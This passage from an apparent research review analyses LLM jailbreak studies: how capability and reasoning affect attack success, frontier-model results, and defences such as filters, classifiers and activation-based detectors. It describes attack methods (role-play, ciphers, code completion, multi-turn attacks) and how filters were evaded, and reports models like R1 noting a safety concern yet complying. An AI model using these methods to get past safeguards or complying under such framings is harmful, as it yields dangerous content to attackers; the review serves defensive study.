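Wei and colleagues found signs of both effects in 2023. Their role-play prompts worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while prompts that combined several techniques failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't understand them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* concluded more generally that GPT-4 was safer against improvised prompts but probably more exposed to attacks that use abilities its safety training did not anticipate. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) supports this conclusion, since its attack, which teaches the model an invented code inside the prompt, was more effective on stronger models.

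A low u probably also explains why program execution did badly in 2023, when ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question in it, and why some small models in JailMeter failed on longer prompts.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and their colleagues at Anthropic directly measured something close to u. They put harmless biology questions inside 28 jailbreaks and checked how much the accuracy of five Claude models fell. Nineteen use ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play and injected instructions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result.

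Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason as much as possible. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that understood nothing would still get some right by guessing. The 33.1% therefore probably understates how often Haiku couldn't make sense of the prompt.

The loss from non-cipher jailbreaks fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% on the stronger models. The loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku could not.

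This explains how a framing can work poorly on one generation of models and well on the next, even if the newer model refuses more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model understands a complicated framing in 20% of requests and complies with 90% of those, for a success rate of 18%. If its successor understands 95% and complies with 70% of those, the success rate rises to about 67%, although the newer model refuses three times as often when it understands. If the developer then trains a third model to refuse this framing, and compliance falls to 10%, the success rate falls to about 10%, this time because the model refuses the requests rather than failing to understand them.

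For role-play and similar framings, u seems to be near its maximum on the tested Claude models at least as capable as Sonnet 4. If these framings work better on one of those models than on another, the cause is probably a difference in c, due to safety training or filters around the model. Framings that are hard to decode can still become more effective as u rises.

u can matter more when requests are hard. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% relative to normal on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but by only 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. Longer jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more, including among the non-cipher ones. In a preliminary test on an agentic biology task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing lost 40% of its performance. A role-play prompt that barely affects a factual answer might therefore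 still spoil a long piece of work.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured how well the models answer inside a jailbreak, not how often the jailbreak gets a harmful answer. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters Anthropic now uses, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't make a jailbreak effective.

### Stronger models as harder targets

The largest study of the opposite effect, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), used language models to attack other language models. It tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets, using four attack methods, including PAIR, on 50 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of up to 25 responses was harmful. Since many models refuse to write jailbreaks, the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers to remove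 their refusals.

They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and attacks on stronger targets mostly succeeded less often. What mattered was the gap between the two, which they defined as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The typical relationship across targets was

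logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target have the same score, the formula gives an attack success rate of 31%. To forecast how well people will do against future models, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%. The formula then gives a rate of about 89% against a target that scores 62%, but 11% against one that scores 95%.

The four methods mostly produce prompts in ordinary language, which even weak targets can read. Nearly every target probably understood them, so the trend across models mainly reflects how willing each model was to comply. Attacks that use an invented code depend much more on whether the target can understand the prompt. Stronger models could therefore be more vulnerable to coded prompts even if they resist stories better, which would fit the evidence that complicated attacks work better on them.

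However, c may fall because of refusal training rather than capability. Newer models are usually both more capable and more thoroughly trained to refuse, and the study can't separate the two effects. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the main fit for targets. They suggest the cause was unusually heavy safety training, since later Llama models returned to the general trend. The forecast for human attackers is also speculative, because a test score is a rough measure of skill at jailbreaking and people can reuse a trick once they find it.

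A smaller comparison found that larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) tested four attacks on ten older models, with 500 prompts per attack. An attack that puts the request inside nested scenarios succeeded on 52% of attempts with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 61% with the 70-billion-parameter version. A cipher attack succeeded on 77% of attempts with the smaller model but only 1% with the larger.

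Wei, Shang and Bai suggest that larger models are better at both following a complicated story and detecting the intent behind a disguised request. This fits the Llama 2 results, but on Llama 3.1 the larger and smaller models were within two percentage points of each other on both attacks. The 77% is surprisingly high for a small model that has to decode a cipher. The judge decided only whether a response was unsafe, so it may have counted harmful text that did not answer the encoded request.

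### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Reasoning models are more capable at many tasks, and they can also examine a prompt before answering it. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three reasoning models with similar models that don't write out their reasoning. They ran 35 tests from garak, a toolkit for finding security weaknesses in language models, and sampled each one three times per model. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a language model to search through many possible jailbreaks and keep the promising ones.

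Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the non-reasoning model, then on the reasoning model.

| Attack | DeepSeek (V3, R1) | Llama (3.3 70B, Nemotron 49B) | Qwen (2.5 Coder, QwQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | 26.0%, 26.2% | 59.6%, 65.9% | 26.1%, 31.3% |
| TAP | 3.7%, 81.5% | 48.1%, 25.9% | 40.7%, 81.5% |
| Appended strings | 0%, 47.4% | 23.1%, 0% | 0%, 42.3% |
| Requests for malware | 89.5%, 64.2% | 75.1%, 70.6% | 88.6%, 61.7% |
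| Prompt injection | 52.0%, 52.6% | 82.0%, 68.0% | 68.1%, 54.1% |
| Malicious web scripts | 37.2%, 0% | 50.0%, 1.1% | 13.3%, 10.0% |

DAN prompts succeeded slightly more often on all three reasoning models, by 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points. TAP succeeded far more often on the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models but less often on the Llama one. Requests for malware and malicious web scripts succeeded less often on all three.

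The TAP results are based on very little data. All six percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from 27 responses. If so, R1 failed 22 times and V3 once. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the responses are independent, but with three samples of each prompt, there may have been only nine different prompts. The researchers may also have reused stored prompts instead of running a new search against each model. The result is a reason to test such attacks on more reasoning models, but it doesn't show how vulnerable those models are.

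Averaged over all the tests, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others. But 17 of the 35 tests use DAN prompts, so one old template family heavily influences that average. If each of the study's seven attack categories counts equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Neither average supports a general claim that reasoning makes models safer or less safe.

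The paired models differ in more than reasoning. Meta made the non-reasoning Llama model, while NVIDIA made the smaller reasoning version. The non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in programming, which may be why it wrote malware so readily.

Several studies have compared DeepSeek's models, which are the best-matched pair. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its jailbreaks from WildGuard, a collection that includes prompts built around hypothetical scenarios.

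| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own test of templates | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| DAN prompts, Krishna and colleagues | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| TAP, Krishna and colleagues | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1 was much more vulnerable than the other model in two tests, equally vulnerable in one and less vulnerable in another. The tests used different requests and judges, so the rates in different rows aren't comparable. Those differences don't easily explain why R1 was more vulnerable in some tests and less vulnerable in another, but the choice of jailbreaks is probably part of the reason.

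R1's advantage on WildGuard may come partly from being safer than V3 even without a jailbreak. On a separate set of 5,694 direct unsafe requests, R1 gave safe responses 51.6% of the time and V3 38.8%. This 13-point difference is about as large as the difference under attack. On DeepSeek's own direct questions, however, V3 was safer than R1, so the baseline depends on which requests are used.

### How R1's reasoning fails

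Zhou and colleagues also read R1's reasoning and identified three ways it fails under attack:

- R1 notes a safety concern but goes on to do what the user asked.
- R1 notes a concern, but the jailbreak misleads it into treating the request as acceptable.
- R1 never raises a concern and starts on the task immediately.

Competing objectives explain the cases where R1 notes the danger and continues anyway. Mismatched generalization is a more natural explanation when no concern appears, because the framing may not resemble anything R1 learned to refuse. The cases where the jailbreak misleads R1 are harder to classify, because R1 checks whether the request is safe, as training should have taught it to, but reaches the wrong answer. The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it can't show which is most common.

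R1 usually refused if its reasoning concluded that a request was unsafe, and otherwise answered. Models without written reasoning tend to refuse at once or not at all. Reasoning therefore gives a model more chance to recognise a jailbreak, but it also gives the framing more chance to influence the decision.

The reasoning can itself contain harmful content. On the WildGuard prompts, 33.2% of R1's final answers were safe, compared with 18.9% of its reasoning. In at least 14% of cases, then, R1 wrote something unsafe while reasoning and gave a safe final answer. A judge that reads only the answer would count these cases as failed attacks, although anyone who can see the reasoning gets the harmful text. (The 33.2% also implies a success rate of 66.8%, not the 73.9% that the study reports elsewhere. It doesn't explain the difference.)

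When R1 and V3 both gave unsafe answers to the same direct request, two automated scoring models rated R1's answers as more helpful. Models with the same attack success rate may therefore differ in how much harm their answers could do.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent models let users turn reasoning up or down. Comparing one model at two settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two separately trained models. In a 2026 test, a researcher put 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks into a single jailbreak and sent them to 23 models. The jailbreak is a reusable template that also contains a persona and a fictional setting, so it combines two approaches that are usually contrasted, templates and scenarios. The table compares some of the models with reasoning off or low and with reasoning high.

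| Model | Reasoning off or low | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |

Reasoning greatly reduced jailbreak success on both Kimi models and on Google's Gemini 3 models. It made almost no difference on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable. The increase on Gemini 2.5 Flash is only 13 requests out of 179, but that is probably more than sampling error.

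The models' written reasoning suggests why the effect varies. Kimi K3 called the prompt a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of cases. Kimi K2.5 still complied with 42 requests, and when it did, it wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning, arguing for example that the information was already public. These responses resemble the cases in which a jailbreak misled R1.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, seems to have accepted the framing immediately and used its reasoning to plan a more detailed answer. The judge counted answers as successes only if they got the highest score for specificity and persuasiveness. Reasoning could therefore have raised the success rate by improving the answers, without making refusals rarer. In the formula, u would have risen while c stayed the same.

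The difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 suggests that reasoning protects a model mainly when its developer has trained it to check for safety as it reasons. Filters may also explain some of the effect, because written reasoning gives a company more text to screen. Meta's service for its Muse Spark 1.1 model blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts when reasoning was at its lowest setting and all 179 when it was set to high.

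A multi-turn attack gave a similar result on an earlier Kimi model. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that it succeeded on 97 of 100 requests with Kimi K2 and 42 with Kimi K2 Thinking, the version built for extended reasoning. The attack needed an average of about 17 turns on the reasoning version but usually succeeded within four on the standard one. Reasoning seems to have made this attack slower as well as less successful, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the reasoning version look even safer.

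Reasoning may be less useful when a model's only job is to identify attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that none of the tested models detected attacks better with reasoning on. This may be because the instructions already tell a detector to look for an attack, while a model answering a user has to consider that possibility without being told to. But the test allowed only a little reasoning, and more might have helped.

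Attackers can also target a model's reasoning directly. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% for several such attacks on reasoning models without added defences.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Current frontier models differ greatly in how well they resist combinations of known techniques. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, including role-play, unfinished documents, code completion and encodings. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

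| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

All four models are highly capable, so capability alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 385 and zero. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' safeguards, which include filters as well as the models' own training. They tested only fixed attacks and excluded methods that keep revising a prompt in response to the target's answers, as the attacks in the capability-gap study do.

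They also rewrote most of the components instead of copying public prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. The results for Grok and Gemini show that familiar techniques can still work when reworded and recombined. But without a comparison to the original prompts, the results don't show how much the rewriting helped.

The newest results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The tracker's summary doesn't separate templates from scenarios, so we can't tell from these rates which framings still work.

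At the chemical-weapons rates, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, only 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, yet 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke at least one model. The competition counts every message as an attempt, so a scenario built up over ten messages lowers the reported rate even if it eventually works.

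## Defences tested on framings they were not built for

A defence that has learned only to recognise particular framings should fail on new ones, while one that recognises the harmful request should still work. Researchers who train their own defence can test this by leaving some framings out of training and then testing on them.

### Four familiar framings and four new ones

In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of harmful requests inside four narrative framings, then attacked it with those four framings and four others.

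| Framings | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four used in training | 100% | 6–10% |
| Four held out | 100% | 86–92% |

On average, training reduced attack success by 92 percentage points on the framings used in training and by 11 on new ones. The model seems to have learned mostly to refuse the framings, though it could apply this to new requests. In an earlier experiment with a single framing, success on examples held out from training fell from 100% to 8%. The same training also reduced success on direct requests from 22% to 4%. Training on the plain harmful requests instead reduced success inside the framing only to 76%.

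The attacking model could revise a prompt after a refusal, so the 86% to 92% success rates probably overstate how often a single fixed prompt would work. But it could also revise prompts in the familiar framings, so this doesn't explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that the results come from one small model trained on four framings. Training on forty might have taught it something more general.

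In the single-framing experiment, the defence only slightly increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, from 9.2% to 10.8%. Half of the training data consisted of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, which probably helped limit the increase. Liang, Jiang and colleagues give no such figure for the model trained on four framings.

Another defence was a strict system prompt with instructions to be suspicious of educational and risk-awareness framings. It reduced attack success from 100% to 20% on Qwen3-8B and from 96% to 8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But refusals on XSTest more than doubled on both models, to 25.3% and 22.1%. Because the prompt describes the framings used in the attack, the result doesn't show how well it would work against others.

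### A defence that did carry over

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a contrasting result. Its method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and learns to turn some of the attention heads up or down as the model processes a prompt. The researchers trained it on plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks, optimised strings of characters and harmless prompts, then tested it on nine types of attack, six of which were not in the training data.

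With only 60 harmful and 60 harmless training prompts, the defence raised the average rejection rate on four open-weight models from 43–87% to 97–100%. If the 2,115 test prompts were divided evenly among the nine attacks, with 235 for each, the rejection rate on the six unseen types must have been at least 96% on every model, even if all the failures were in those six.

However, an unseen type of attack doesn't always use an unseen framing. Several of the attacks Obidov and colleagues describe use different algorithms to produce strings of odd characters, and a defence trained on one kind of string may detect another by its appearance. Liang, Jiang and colleagues held out framings written in ordinary prose, which is closer to the question here.

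The two studies may also differ in how much harmless text their defences refuse. Obidov and colleagues measured this with 250 prompts that sound harmful but are benign in context. Refusals rose by about four to six points, much less than with the internal edits that restored refusal in role-play prompts. This check is necessary because, judged only by rejection rate, ordinary fine-tuning on the same 120 examples would look like an excellent defence that carries over to new attacks. Every fine-tuned model rejected at least 97% of attacks, but these models also refused 90% to 96% of the benign prompts that sound harmful and answered only 10% to 24% of ordinary prompts.

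### The same defence against different attacks

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests five existing defences against 13 attacks. The table shows four of the defences on Llama 3 8B. The self-reminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt. Llama Guard is a separate model that screens prompts, while Hidden State Guard screens them using internal activations. The circuit breaker fine-tunes the model itself. The last four columns give the percentage by which each defence reduced the attack's success rate.

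| Attack | Success with no defence | Self-reminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated templates (GPTFUZZER) | 23% | 93% | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Code completion (CodeAttack) | 58% | 93% | 93% | 100% | 29% |
| Persuasive appeals | 39% | 94% | 36% | 100% | 96% |
| Rewriting inside a scenario (ReNeLLM) | 66% | 79% | 27% | 100% | 61% |
| Other languages | 47% | 95% | 72% | 49% | 78% |
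| Several turns of conversation | 68% | 62% | 52% | 46% | 24% |

The circuit breaker stopped most template attacks, but CodeAttack still succeeded about 41% of the time. We would expect this if the defence's training covered template-like text better than code. On Mistral 7B, however, the same method reduced CodeAttack's success by 80%, so the gap depends on the model as well as the defence.

Hidden State Guard stopped every attack in the first four rows, which is good evidence that a defence can work across very different framings. It was much weaker against other languages and long conversations. These results don't show whether it had learned to recognise harmful requests or had seen more kinds of jailbreak in training.

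Xu and colleagues found that most of the defences barely affected performance on maths and logic tasks. But performance on those tasks is a poor guide to how models with these defences respond to harmless fiction or questions about sensitive topics. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested the self-reminder and another prompt-based defence, RPO, on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and programming tasks, but the defences raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

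### Separating the goal from the framing

A detector that represents a prompt's framing separately from its goal might recognise a suspicious framing whatever the request. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues tried to build such a detector, FrameShield, in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026).

GPT-4.1 rewrote known jailbreak prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. The dataset also includes versions with harmless goals, and every goal as a plain request. Its 6,269 prompts form about 87,000 pairs that share a goal and 89,000 that share a framing.

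A small network then takes the language model's activations for each prompt and produces two lists of numbers, g for the goal and f for the framing. Its training minimises roughly

contrast loss + 0.5 × (g · f)² + reconstruction error

The contrast loss is low when prompts have similar g if they share a goal and different g if they don't, and likewise for f and framing. The second term discourages g and f from carrying the same information. The third makes sure that g and f together contain enough information to rebuild the original activations.

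FrameShield ignores the goal g and compares the framing f with the framings of about 1,200 benign prompts. It finds the main directions that together account for 80% of the variance in the benign framings, then measures how much of a new prompt's f lies outside them. It flags the prompt if this amount exceeds the 95th percentile.

Using the best layer for each model, FrameShield classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly across eight open-weight models, averaging 81%. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, averaged 67%.

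Farzam and colleagues tested the FrameShield detector on goal categories missing from its benign reference set, but not on new framings. Average accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and on Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 94% to 65%. A version that always uses the last layer started lower, at 73%, but barely changed. To test the idea behind FrameShield, they would have to withhold every prompt with certain framings and check whether the detector still flagged the harmful ones.

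There is also reason to doubt that f represents only the framing. On Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in f and the goal explained 18%. Many benign prompts in the collection also have the same kind of framing as the harmful ones. In the published examples, a film consultant describes how a character cheats in online exams, and another describes how a character protects creative work from piracy. A detector that used only the framing should classify these two prompts the same way. FrameShield's accuracy therefore probably depends partly on information about the goal that remains in f.

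These benign prompts can be used to measure how often a detector flags harmless fiction. The paper doesn't report false alarms separately, but we can estimate them from its accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms). If half of the test prompts were benign, FrameShield wrongly flagged about 15% of them on Llama 2 7B with the chosen layer, and about 80% with the last layer. Either rate would make FrameShield hard to use in a product for novelists or screenwriters.

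### Judging the text inside a program

When a program contains a request in plain English, a simpler approach is to extract the English and check it alone. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tried this on prompts from their own simulated-execution attack. A second language model copies every sentence and text string in the prompt word for word and classifies each one separately. If it classifies any of them as harmful, it flags the whole prompt.

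| Judge | Whole prompt | Piece by piece, without copying | With copying | False alarms on borderline prompts, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 77% | 100% | 12% |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 61% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 64% | 87% | 3% |

The first three columns of figures show how many harmful prompts each judge detected. Copying out the text accounts for most of the improvement, since telling the judge to reason about the parts without copying them added only 2 to 11 points. Llama Guard 4, a model of similar size built to detect unsafe content, caught 63% of the same prompts.

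These judges only had to classify the prompt, not complete the program, but the code still made them miss harmful requests. This is evidence that an unfamiliar form can hide a request even without pressure to finish a task. Hiding the request can't fully explain the attack's success, though, because Gemma and Qwen recognised 70% and 62% of the prompts as harmful when judging them whole, but complied with nearly all of the requests when they were the targets.

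The false alarms in the last column are on ambiguous but harmless prompts. On ordinary benign prompts, including some with code, the method raised false alarms at most 1% of the time. Llama Guard 4 raised none on either set, so the method's better detection comes with more false alarms. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas expect most false alarms on harmless prompts with large program structures like those in the attack, but they didn't test any. They describe the method as a way to study the attack, not as a finished defence.

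The method flags a whole prompt if any piece of it is harmful, so it would also flag legitimate test data for a toxicity filter. It might not help much against requests written in formal logic or with their words reversed, because there is no plain English request to copy out.

### Filters on the prompt and the answer

Most companies don't rely only on the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (December 2025), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested jailbreaks against complete systems, in which one filter checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The study covers ten attacks, seven models and six filters, with 417 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic.

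An attack on such a system has to get past the first filter, get a harmful answer from the model, and get that answer past the second filter. *DoubtProbe* (2026) points out that a filter that judges a role-play prompt has to interpret the same text that the attacker wrote to mislead the model. A filter on the answer doesn't have to understand the program or story that produced it, so it can recognise a clear set of harmful instructions even when the framing misled the model.

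The next table shows how often two filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, flagged prompts and answers.

| Attack and model | Success with no filter | OpenAI, prompt | OpenAI, answer | Llama Guard, prompt | Llama Guard, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4o | 71% | 10% | 59% | 39% | 85% |
| ReNeLLM, GPT-4o | 76% | 29% | 57% | 90% | 93% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 62% | 73% | 19% | 87% | 53% |

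Checking the answer was far more effective than checking the prompt against CodeChameleon's coding task, but the reverse was true for DeepInception's nested story. DeepInception words the request plainly, which makes the prompt easy to flag, but the fictional answer may look harmless, as it did to some of the judges Gao tested. The comparison involves two different models, so the quality of their answers may explain some of the difference.

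OpenAI's filter missed both the prompt and the answer in 41% of the CodeChameleon attempts. That doesn't mean that 41% of attempts succeeded against the complete system, because GPT-4o refused or gave a useless answer in some of them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calculates the success rate against a filtered model as

success with no filter × share of attacks the filter misses

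This would give 71% × 41%, or 29%, but only if the filter misses successful and failed attacks equally often. Without that assumption, the published figures are consistent with any rate from 12% to 41%. The true rate is probably below 29%, because a filter on answers should flag harmful ones more often than useless ones.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. This is less impressive because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every benign request. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a better example. Used as a filter for GPT-4o, it missed at most 4% of any attack but flagged 14% of benign requests, compared with 5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 6% for Llama Guard.

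Filters flagged some plainly worded benign requests, including ones for a poem about the Holocaust and a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Xin and colleagues did not test harmless requests inside stories or programs, so the false-alarm rates for fiction and code could be higher.

The attacks also weren't designed to get past these filters, and an attacker who can keep revising a prompt may succeed much more often. Llama Guard flagged 90% of ReNeLLM prompts here, but in the comparison by Xu and colleagues it reduced the same attack's success by only 27% on Llama 3 8B. In their tests, attacks could use the defended system's responses to improve the next prompt, which may explain much of the difference. An answer filter may also miss the kind of partial answers that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found to be common.

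### Classifiers in a deployed product

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters for a deployed model. Its earlier system judged the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got around this by scattering a request through a harmless-looking program, or by having the model answer in language that seemed innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

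The researchers replaced the prompt filter with a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together while the model is writing. They trained it on artificial examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rule about content should apply to any framing, provided the classifier can identify the subject of the exchange. Checking the answer as well as the prompt makes that easier, because the model often has to reassemble a scattered request to answer it.

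People trying to break the earlier system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. They found two in 226,000 with the new classifier, about half the rate, but with so few weaknesses the difference could easily be due to chance. The new classifier also used a larger model to check answers, so the lower rate may not come only from seeing the prompt.

The final version adds a first check that takes less compute and uses the model's own activations, and it sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts had found jailbreaks for an intermediate version that worked across questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

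In a trial that monitored real traffic without blocking anything, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The earlier system had refused 0.38%. Both rates are far below the 5% or 6% for ordinary content filters, but most Claude users never ask about anything close to these weapons, so the system could frequently refuse chemists, biology students or thriller writers and still have a low overall rate. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues would have to report the rate for harmless requests on those subjects, including ones written as fiction or code.
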